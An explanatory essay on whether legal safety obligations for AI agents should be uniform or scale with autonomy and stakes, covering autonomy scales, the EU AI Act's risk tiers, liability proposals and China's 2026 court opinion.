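# Should safety obligations for AI agents be uniform or scale with autonomy and risk?

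## AI agents, autonomy, stakes and the obligations in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, using tools that change something outside the conversation. A chatbot that only explains how to book a flight would become an agent if it were given a browser and a payment card to make the booking. Agents now range from assistants that ask before every step to systems that work for days unattended. Lawmakers have to decide whether all of them should carry the same safety obligations, meaning legal duties such as testing or incident reporting. Obligations could instead grow with an agent's autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person directing, approving or checking its steps. They could also grow with its stakes, meaning how much harm its actions could do, how many people the harm would reach and how hard it would be to undo.

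The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and evaluate agents, found no widely accepted definition. The leading companies also differ. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's researchers used a looser definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, and counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and covers them only because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough.

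The definition of "agent" matters because it is the first threshold for whether a law written for "agents" applies to a system. A language model that calls tools in a fixed order is an agent under Anthropic's looser definition but probably not under its stricter one.

### Why autonomy and stakes are separate

The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and an agent with low autonomy as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. Researchers have published scales that grade autonomy in five or six steps. Autonomy differs from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable model wait for permission.

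Users also decide how much autonomy an agent has, so the same product can have different levels of autonomy in different offices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that newer users let it run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped watching.

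Stakes are harder to define. The closest academic term is "efficacy", which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses for an agent's power to affect its surroundings. Efficacy depends on how much control the agent has and how much those surroundings matter to human life. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it on a grid with three kinds of environment: simulated, mediated (people carry out what the agent proposes) and physical. An agent with a few limited actions in the physical world gets the same score as one with moderate control that works through people. They offer the grid as a rough heuristic, and some agents don't fit it. For example, an agent that transfers funds fits none of the three environments, because it needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object.

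Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate efficacy by comparing a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with an agent that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The comparison changes two properties at once, because the trading agent can do more damage and also acts without a person in between. Four hypothetical agents show how the two properties can vary separately.

| Agent | What it does | Autonomy | Stakes |
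|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Writes replies to routine email and saves each draft once its user approves | Low | Low |
| File sorter | Renames and sorts copies of a company's documents overnight, with nobody watching | High | Low |
| Hiring recommender | Ranks job applicants and updates their records after a recruiter signs off | Low | High |
| Payment agent | Pays a company's suppliers from its bank account, with nobody approving the payments | High | High |

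The file sorter has low stakes only because it works on copies. If it worked on the originals, the stakes would rise but its autonomy would stay the same. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of agents' actions, lists the deletion of a database by the coding company Replit's AI agent as an example of catastrophic loss to an organisation. The hiring recommender has low autonomy because a recruiter signs off on its recommendations. The recruiter may catch some mistakes, but any they miss harm applicants just as much.

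Autonomy and risk also diverge in real agents. Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, from 1 to 10 for risk and separately for autonomy. It then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, about what the file sorter would score. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both.

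Autonomous cryptocurrency trading, the closest match in the data to the payment agent, scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. The risk score looks low, which may be partly because Claude rated calls one at a time, and a thousand small trades can lose far more than any one of them. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades were real. The sample covers only one company's customers, and nearly half of it is software engineering, so it is a poor guide to how common each kind of agent is. But it is decent evidence that autonomy and stakes do not always rise together in practice.

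### The obligations and who bears them

The two most important parties are the provider, which develops an agent or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work or services. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, adds that a provider may give the system away free and that a person using AI for private purposes is not a deployer. A software company that sells the payment agent under its own name is the provider, and a retailer that lets it pay suppliers is the deployer. One company can be both. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that there is often another party involved. If the software company runs its agent on someone else's general-purpose model, the maker of that model has separate duties.

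Six obligations are in dispute: testing before release, logging, human oversight, incident reporting, registration and liability. For the first five, the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems are an example of how to divide responsibility between providers and deployers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* lists the provider's duties, which are due to start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties.

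- The provider tests the system before release, through a "conformity assessment" that checks it against the Act's requirements.
- Both parties keep the logs under their control, the deployer for at least six months.
- The provider indicates how people should oversee the system, and the deployer assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- A deployer that identifies a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to property, immediately informs the provider and then the authorities.
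- The provider registers the system, and a public body may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

Liability, by contrast, makes a company pay after the harm, so no official has to classify the agent beforehand, and the amount the company pays grows with the damage even when the rule is the same for everyone. An EU directive is bringing software developers and providers of AI systems under strict liability, which means that a victim need not prove carelessness. Product Law Perspective (2026) reports that the change applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that the bank JPMorgan leaves its agent's losses with the customer. If the payment agent sends £50,000 to the wrong account, the retailer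 may have no claim under the directive.

Politicians still disagree about whether to go further. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

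### Risk and uncertainty

Most proposals to vary these obligations appeal to risk, which in its simplest form is a product:

risk = probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose one in 50 of the drafting assistant's emails contains a mistake that costs £5 to put right. The risk is 10p an email. If the payment agent goes wrong once in 10,000 payments, at a cost of £20,000, the risk is £2 a payment. The payment agent errs 200 times less often but carries 20 times the risk per action. The AI Act defines risk more loosely, as a "combination" of probability and severity. This is useful because simple multiplication treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 million as equal to the certain loss of £1, and a regulator may reasonably care more about the first.

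Risk also depends on safeguards. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how regulators start with the inherent risk of a business's activities, then adjust for the quality of its management and controls to reach a net risk. A £100 spending cap would sharply reduce the payment agent's net risk without changing its autonomy, at least for payments under the cap.

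Scaling obligations with risk requires an estimate of probability, and often nobody has one. Black and Baldwin distinguish frequent incidents, where regulators can estimate how often things go wrong, from rare events that yield no reliable figure and from true uncertainty, where probability can't be estimated even in principle. Mistakes in routine email are frequent incidents, but a new kind of agent acting freely in a payment system has almost no track record. A regulator can classify that agent by the worst it could do, assume that the unknown probability is high, or wait for data, but cannot calculate which of these to choose. In a later article, *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2016) argue that selecting and ranking risks always involves political and moral choices, and uncertainty makes those choices harder to hide behind a score.

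### From British inspectors to AI law

Risk-based regulation directs rules or enforcement effort at the activities that regulators judge most dangerous. It began because regulators had more rules than they could enforce in every firm all the time. They had always enforced selectively, and the new frameworks made them do it openly. In Black and Baldwin's account, a regulator sets its objectives, decides how much risk it will tolerate, assesses and scores each firm, and then sends inspectors to the firms with the worst scores.

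In Britain, the Hampton Review of 2005 on reducing administrative burdens endorsed the risk-based frameworks of the Financial Services Authority, the Environment Agency, the Food Standards Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, and recommended that every regulator take a risk-based approach to enforcement. By the end of the decade, UK regulators had a statutory duty to use such frameworks. Australia's banking regulator adapted the Canadian and British models, Dutch and Indonesian regulators adapted Australia's, and France and Colombia adopted the British one.

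After the financial crisis of 2007–9, many people believed that risk-based regulation had failed to protect the British public from the collapse of the banks. Baldwin and Black trace part of the failure to a prevailing belief that checking the stability of each bank separately was enough. Regulators overlooked the danger in the connections between banks. In *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, a later interview with The Regulatory Review, Julia Black suggested that general-purpose AI models could pose a similar problem because many firms may come to depend on a few suppliers. All four example agents could run on the same model, and a regulator who scored them one by one would miss this shared dependence.

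The approach reached AI through the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) describe as risk-based, with four risk categories. The Act's categories determine which rules apply, whereas Hampton was concerned with how regulators enforce rules.

### Different rules, or different inspection

In the interview, Black describes two levels of risk-based regulation, which people often confuse. Lawmakers can set stricter requirements for more dangerous activities, so that each tier has its own rules. Regulators can also apply the same rules to every firm but spend more time on the more dangerous ones, inspecting some premises every six months and others every two years.

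Neither level requires the other, so imposing the same obligations on all agents need not mean giving them all the same attention. A speed limit, Black's example of a uniform rule, stays the same whatever the road conditions, but police can put their patrols where crashes happen. Likewise, a law could require logs from both the file sorter and the payment agent, and the regulator could read the payment agent's logs every quarter and the file sorter's only after a complaint.

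Black finds uniform rules attractive mainly because they are clear and cost little to write or enforce. But they always cover some harmless things or miss some dangerous ones, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worry that identical standards for very different agents would do the same. The case for uniform inspection is weaker, since no regulator has enough staff for it and inspectors will end up prioritizing some firms anyway. One legal services regulator told Black that its inspectors had been spending most of their summers inspecting firms by the seaside.

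The distinction also affects how far the older evidence applies to AI. Much of the British experience concerns how regulators target inspections, so it is stronger evidence about how to supervise agents under a given set of rules than about whether to write different rules for them. A firm that a regulator wrongly scores as low-risk still has to obey the law, but an agent placed in too low a legal tier may be exempt from the duty altogether.

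### Four positions

There are four main answers to how the obligations themselves should vary:

- Obligations should rise with autonomy, because the less a person directs or checks an agent, the fewer chances anyone has to stop a mistake.
- Obligations should follow stakes and use, because what matters is who could get hurt and how badly, however many approvals the agent asks for.
- Every agent should carry the same duties whatever its autonomy, because harm from a closely supervised agent is still harm and nobody should be able to escape a duty through a label.
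- Every agent should carry a common minimum of duties, with stricter ones added for agents that are more autonomous, more dangerous or both.

These answers conflict over the file sorter and the hiring recommender. If obligations rise with autonomy, the file sorter has more of them, which most job applicants will think is backwards. If obligations rise with stakes, the hiring recommender has more, and the file sorter may have none until someone gives it access to the original files, even though it runs all night without supervision. Identical duties avoid ranking the two, but they require as much of the drafting assistant as of the payment agent. A common minimum reduces that problem, but lawmakers still have to decide whether the file sorter or the hiring recommender gets the extra duties.

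## The case for obligations that rise with autonomy

If the drafting assistant puts the wrong date in an email, its user may notice before approving the draft. Nobody is there to notice when the payment agent gets an account number wrong, so unless an automatic check stops the payment, the money leaves. The argument for tying obligations to autonomy starts from this difference:

1. Every agent makes some mistakes.
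2. A person who checks an agent's work can stop some of them before they take effect.
3. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer mistakes a person has the chance to stop.
4. To keep the harm at the same level, the agent must make fewer mistakes or have automatic safeguards that stop more of them.
5. Providers will often not pay for this unless the law makes them, because much of the harm falls on other people.

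The fifth step is weakest where the harm falls on paying customers, who can complain or leave. It is stronger for job applicants, say, who never chose the agent. The first four steps come down to a formula:

expected harm = actions × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per error

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error that takes effect costs £100. If a person catches 90% of the errors, one of the ten takes effect and the expected harm is £100. If nobody checks, all ten take effect and the expected harm is £1,000. To bring it back to £100 without a person checking, the provider would have to cut the error rate to 0.1% or add automatic checks that catch 90% of errors.

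Autonomy can also increase the number of actions an agent takes, since an agent that waits for approval can act only as fast as a person approves. If removing the approval step lets the same agent take 10,000 actions, the expected harm is £10,000.

The formula also treats each error as separate, so it understates the risk from an unsupervised agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a 100-step task, and everything it does afterwards may build on that error. A check every ten steps could limit how much work rests on the error, though it would not make the agent more accurate.

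But the harm per error can outweigh all of this. At £1 per error, the original 1,000 unchecked actions cause only £10 of expected harm, a tenth of what the closely supervised agent caused at £100 per error. So autonomy alone does not determine how strict the obligations should be.

### The driving levels

Obligations that rise with autonomy require a scale for measuring it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted theirs from the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which describe how a car and its driver divide the work.

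| Level | Car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | Acts only as its user dictates |
| 1 | A single automated system assists the driver | Does one task by itself, with its user directly overseeing the rest |
| 2 | Combines automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged | Does a range of tasks, but its user must stay engaged and ready to take over |
| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control | Does most tasks independently, but needs its user's input for critical decisions |
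| 4 | Drives itself under specific conditions, with no need for the driver to intervene | Does everything by itself in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing it outside them |
| 5 | Drives itself under all conditions | Does everything with no oversight or control |

The scale suits cars partly because the stakes vary little from car to car. Nearly every car is heavy and fast enough to kill someone, so a regulator who knows how a car and its driver share the driving knows much of what matters. The stakes vary far more among agents, even at the same level, since the file sorter and the payment agent could both be at level 4.

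### Four dimensions and two profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by scoring agents on three properties besides autonomy. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its surroundings. Goal complexity is how far the agent has to break a goal into smaller ones and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. Each is scored from 0 to 5, and the four scores together make up the agent's profile.

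Two of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples are Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving car. The table gives both systems' scores and the oversight they recommend for agents with low and high scores on each dimension.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | Waymo | Oversight for a low score | Oversight for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 4 | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent |
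| Efficacy | 1 | 4 | Basic controls | Comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 4 | Comparing what the agent produced with what its user asked for | Techniques for judging work that people can't easily evaluate, including inspection of the model's internal reasoning |
| Generality | 1 | 2 | Measures specific to one field | Measures that span several fields |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves but scores 3 for autonomy because people still start and end the games and deal with technical problems. Waymo's car scores 4 because it handles traffic by itself but may ask a person for help in unusual situations. The two are only one level apart in autonomy but much further apart in efficacy, because AlphaGo can change only the result of a game, while the car drives on public roads.

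Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model that could operate a browser and other tools, also scores 3 for autonomy. A law based on autonomy alone would put it in the same tier as AlphaGo, even though Claude scores 3 for efficacy and AlphaGo scores 1.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the strength of oversight to correspond directly to an agent's independence. But on the autonomy scale, they describe oversight only for level 1 (periodic review) and level 4 (continuous monitoring). A regulator would have to decide what to require at level 3, the level they assign to the only tool-using language model in their examples.

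### Five user roles and a certificate

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines each level by what the agent leaves for the user to do.

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** the user and the agent both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
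- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants sign-off for a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues show that one agent could work at any of these levels with the same model, tools and task. Their agent's task is to research the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, it suggests search queries while the user reads reports. At level 5, it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts.

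One reason to regulate autonomy is that a law can require providers to make an agent pause for human input, while no law can make a model commit fewer mistakes by ordering it.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again, although a minor update might get a quicker review.

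Tests could then differ by level. Feng and colleagues suggest evaluating long-term planning more rigorously for agents at levels 4 and 5. For levels 2 and 3, they suggest that developers focus on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments.

The tests themselves are harder to design. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding a little more user involvement in each round until it succeeds often enough. The involvement it needed determines its level. This seems to work for agents that stop and ask, but not for an agent that never asks and often fails. That agent would miss the target when working alone and so be rated below level 5, even though nobody would be checking it in actual use. Under the formula, a high error rate with no errors caught is the worst combination.

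A certificate also can't show whether the person who approves an agent's actions is paying attention. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve whatever they see. If the approver in the earlier example caught one error in ten instead of nine in ten, the expected harm would be £900, only slightly less than the £1,000 expected with no approver. Feng and colleagues also compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a click of approval first. Company safety frameworks might rate the second as safer, but if the user clicks without checking, the risks are about the same. A law that relaxed its requirements for level 4 would need evidence that approvers catch errors.

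### Moving liability towards developers

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, extends similar reasoning from preventing harm to assigning liability for it. It proposes five levels of agent autonomy, with liability shifting from the user to the developer as the user's control decreases. "Developer" covers everyone who builds the model, the surrounding software or the finished agent, because a victim can rarely tell which of them caused the harm.

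The brief's model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible for that instead. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, an insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the crash.

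Interface would leave liability for agents mostly with users at levels 1 to 3 and move it towards developers at levels 4 and 5, though the brief is not quite consistent, since its summary has the shift beginning at level 3. In Interface's view, levels 1 to 3 probably don't carry enough risk to justify strict liability, but level 5 may. At level 4, it depends on built-in checks, such as sign-off for transactions.

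Interface expects this to change how companies build agents. If level 5 carried a higher standard of care, a developer might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that asks before it spends money. If the law treated all levels alike, developers would have less reason to build good controls. Interface also suggests mandatory audits and pre-release testing for more autonomous agents, and a registry or approval process for the most autonomous ones.

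Interface acknowledges three weaknesses in this approach. Users who can't be held liable may deploy a very autonomous agent without much thought, so Interface wants neither side to be fully exempt from liability. Self-driving cars in Britain also need official authorisation before they go on the road, but agents have no equivalent, so customers have less assurance that an agent is safe. When the brief came out in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the Act's liability rules worked.

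Another difficulty is that the developer often doesn't choose the agent's level of autonomy. Suppose a software company sells the payment agent with approvals switched on, and the retailer switches them off, giving the agent more autonomy. Under a simple version of the rule, the software company would carry more of the liability for a decision it did not make. One fix would be to increase the software company's liability only for autonomy it designed or advertised, and leave the retailer responsible for the approvals it removed.

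### What China's top court says

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion instructing lower courts to consider autonomy in disputes involving AI (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). The opinion covers AI in general, and its liability rules apply after harm has happened. It does not create duties to test or register an agent before release.

Article 3 makes ordinary fault the default, so a company or user pays only if it was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter rule. To decide whether somebody was at fault, and how badly, judges should weigh several factors together:

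- how and where people were using the AI
- its degree of autonomy
- how transparent the technology is
- the potential risks and how far they reach
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

*China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, a summary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that responsibility rests with people and organisations, never with the AI.

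Article 3 does not specify which way autonomy should count. A judge might reasonably count it against a provider that released a highly autonomous agent with weak safeguards, and in favour of a user who had no chance to step in. That would come close to Interface's proposal, but the court has not said that autonomy should count this way. In *规则转译* (2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), the law professor Sun Haoliang reads the listed factors, including autonomy, as marking the limits of the duty of care that developers, service providers and users each owe. Sun thinks these limits are meant to stop excessive liability from holding back innovation. Sun's interpretation does not bind judges.

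In its own explanations, the court put more weight on use and control. The drafters thought that different uses of AI call for different liability rules, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报. Li Jian, who heads the court's third civil division, said that liability should match a party's control and duty of care, as 刘 reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). Li's view is close to the principle behind the British law, but he was talking about copyright infringement by AI-generated content, where an agent's autonomy is rarely the issue.

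China's liability rules for cars are a clearer example of responsibility shifting with control. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reported that, under guiding cases on criminal liability, drivers who switch on assisted driving remain fully responsible for driving safely. For compensation, however, responsibility can be shared. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster, Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained that under the September opinion the driver, manufacturer and seller of a car with assisted driving pay compensation according to their responsibility, or equally if their shares can't be determined. For self-driving cars, Sun points to product liability, under which courts consider the car's ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had when deciding whether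 the car was defective.

### The case for banning full autonomy

Some researchers would limit how autonomous agents can be. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite them and take a slightly softer position. They consider full autonomy undesirable because people lose control of the system, but they make an exception for an agent whose effects are wholly contained, whose capabilities are limited and which reliably does what people want.

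A ban is easiest to defend when a single error would be enormous or irreversible. If an agent takes 1,000 unchecked actions with an error rate of one per million, and an error would cost £1 billion, the expected harm is still £1 million. It would be hard to confirm such a low error rate by testing, because a million trial runs might produce one failure or none. Someone who accepts this may prefer to keep a person in the loop regardless of the test results.

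Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. Most supporters of a ban could probably accept that exemption.

The other exception is more awkward for them because it covers work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer corrects five of them but also overrules eight decisions that were right. There are now 13 errors, so the review has increased the harm. The simple formula leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that checking can only help. In such cases, a ban on full autonomy would require human involvement even though it is more dangerous.

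The ban's reach also depends on which definition of full autonomy lawmakers choose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define a fully autonomous system as one with no oversight or control, so a ban using their definition would exclude any agent with a working off switch. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent has an off switch and logs, so a ban using their definition would cover far more products. It could cover the overnight file sorter if its users can only watch it and switch it off.

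### Is autonomy a poor measure of danger?

The most common objection to this approach is that an agent's autonomy is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. Feng and colleagues themselves describe an agent that runs constantly in the background without supervision but can only use a calculator. This agent is highly autonomous but could do little harm unless someone relied on its calculations for something important.

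The usual reply is to combine autonomy with efficacy. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework, efficacy helps determine how much risk an agent poses, and autonomy indicates how closely people need to watch it. On that reading, AlphaGo gets little regulation because it can't affect anything outside the game, and Waymo gets a lot because it scores highly on both.

This is a good reply, but it needs a rule for combining the scores, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't provide. If strict duties required a high score on both, the calculator agent would be exempt, as it should be, but so would the hiring recommender, because a recruiter approves its work. If a high score on either were enough, the recommender might be covered, but the calculator agent would be too. Multiplying the two scores, as the expected-harm formula does, avoids both cut-offs, but then a regulator has to estimate the harm per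 error, and autonomy was attractive because that is difficult to do.

Interface's case for basing obligations on autonomy is roughly that lists of high-risk uses work for a system confined to one field, but a general-purpose agent might book a restaurant in the morning and move money in the afternoon. The stakes are hard to know in advance, but the provider can at least say when the agent will stop and ask. Interface admits that measuring autonomy reliably is still an open research problem. Its own levels also depend on how many kinds of task an agent handles and whether it can access the open web, so they don't measure autonomy alone.

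Another way to combine the two is to limit an agent's autonomy according to the stakes. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for large numbers of less important decisions. Their certificates would work similarly, since each sets a maximum level for a particular environment. A regulator could let the payment agent act alone on payments below £100 and require a person's approval above that. This looks more practical than a single scale of duties, because it targets the actions that are worth having a person check. It would do nothing about the hiring recommender, which already waits for a recruiter's approval.

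## The case for obligations that follow stakes and use

The hiring recommender does nothing until a recruiter signs off, so it ranks near the bottom on a scale of autonomy. But suppose several employers use it to rank 20,000 applicants a year, and it wrongly marks down 2% of them. Even if recruiters catch half of those 400 mistakes, 200 people lose an interview they should have had. The file sorter, by contrast, sorts 100,000 copies with nobody watching and misfiles 1% of them. If each misfiled copy wastes 10p of somebody's time, the damage is £100, and the company still has the originals.

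Recruiters may well catch fewer than half of the mistakes an agent makes when it ranks job applicants. A recruiter who approves a shortlist reads the applications at the top, but the applicants the agent treated unfairly are further down. If the agent has learned to prefer one kind of applicant, it also treats the same people unfairly at every employer that uses it. Approval works much better for mistakes the user can see, such as a wrong date in an email.

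People who want obligations to follow stakes and use argue that agents should be regulated for the harm they could do, which depends mostly on what they are used for and who is affected. A company that sells hiring software knows both before the first sale, so lawmakers can name the dangerous uses in advance and attach duties to them. The law can then require human approval as one safeguard, rather than relaxing other duties when a human approves the agent's actions, so a provider gains nothing by adding an approval button that nobody takes seriously.

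### The four tiers of the EU AI Act

The main example is the EU's AI Act. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, sums up its principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The duties start at different times, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk ones. The table splits the high-risk tier in two because its halves have different start dates.

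| Tier | What falls into it | What the law requires | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use AI for them | 2 February 2025 for eight practices; 2 December 2026 for the ninth, which covers sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | Certain uses in eight areas | Testing, logging, human oversight, registration and other duties | 2 December 2027 |
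| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | AI in products such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside safety assessment | Broadly the same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Systems that talk to people or generate content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on sale |
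| Minimal | Everything else | Nothing specific to the tier | None |

The eight areas in Annex III, each with its own list of uses, are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is high-risk under the employment area, however its provider describes the technology.

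The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. EU lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They also kept an exception for systems already on the market when the rules begin. If a provider starts selling the hiring recommender in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterward, and the high-risk duties apply only if it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

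### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software in a listed area does nothing dangerous, so Article 6(3) lets a provider show that its system poses no significant risk. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
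- prepare the ground for an assessment.

Ebers says a tool that finds duplicates in a dataset or one that polishes language could qualify. An agent that only converted CVs into a common format would probably qualify too.

The hiring recommender would not be exempt, though its provider might call ranking a preparatory task because a recruiter decides afterwards. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, points out that no exemption is available to a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance at work is a standard case of profiling.

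A provider that uses the exemption has to write down its reasoning before the product goes on sale, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

### Where autonomy enters the Act

The Act's definition of an AI system covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy". Ebers notes that the definition sets no minimum, so it includes simple software as well as agents. Autonomy is not a criterion in the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft European Commission guidelines state explicitly that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it can't change the system's purpose. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) adds that human involvement may still matter for the exemption, since two of the four conditions depend on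 what a person has done or will do.

Autonomy matters more once a system is high-risk. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ...". The recruiter's approval is therefore part of what the law requires of the hiring recommender. If the recommender began rejecting applicants without approval, it would stay in the same tier but need stronger oversight.

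The Act thus mostly uses stakes to decide whether the strict duties apply and autonomy to decide how much oversight they require. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give efficacy and autonomy similar roles. But Article 14 imposes no duty for an agent outside the high-risk tier, however autonomous it is.

Autonomy could also affect which uses the Commission adds to the list in future, because Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. The 2026 amendments mention agents by name only once, in a set of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code shows authorities which kinds of technology an assessor is competent to test and creates no duties for agents.

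### Separate rules for general-purpose models

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates separately from the agent. The model's provider must supply technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including evaluation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail), incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

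Unlike the Act's use-based obligations, these duties apply whatever customers do with the model. Autonomy also matters more here, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Under the Commission's guidelines, a software company that builds the payment agent on someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if it retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing power.

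### The four example agents under the Act

| Agent | Likely tier | Reason | What would make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Transparency | It deals with a person and generates text | Judging job applicants before it drafts the replies |
| File sorter | Minimal | It deals with nobody and only moves and renames copies | Sorting job applications by quality |
| Hiring recommender | High-risk | Ranking candidates is a listed use | It already is |
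| Payment agent | Minimal, or transparency if it writes to suppliers | Paying invoices is not a listed use | Judging whether a person is creditworthy |

The drafting assistant and the payment agent could both have to tell people that they are AI. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this duty covers agents that interact with people, but not agents that only communicate with other machines. If the payment agent only sends instructions straight to the bank's computers, it does not have to tell anyone that it is AI.

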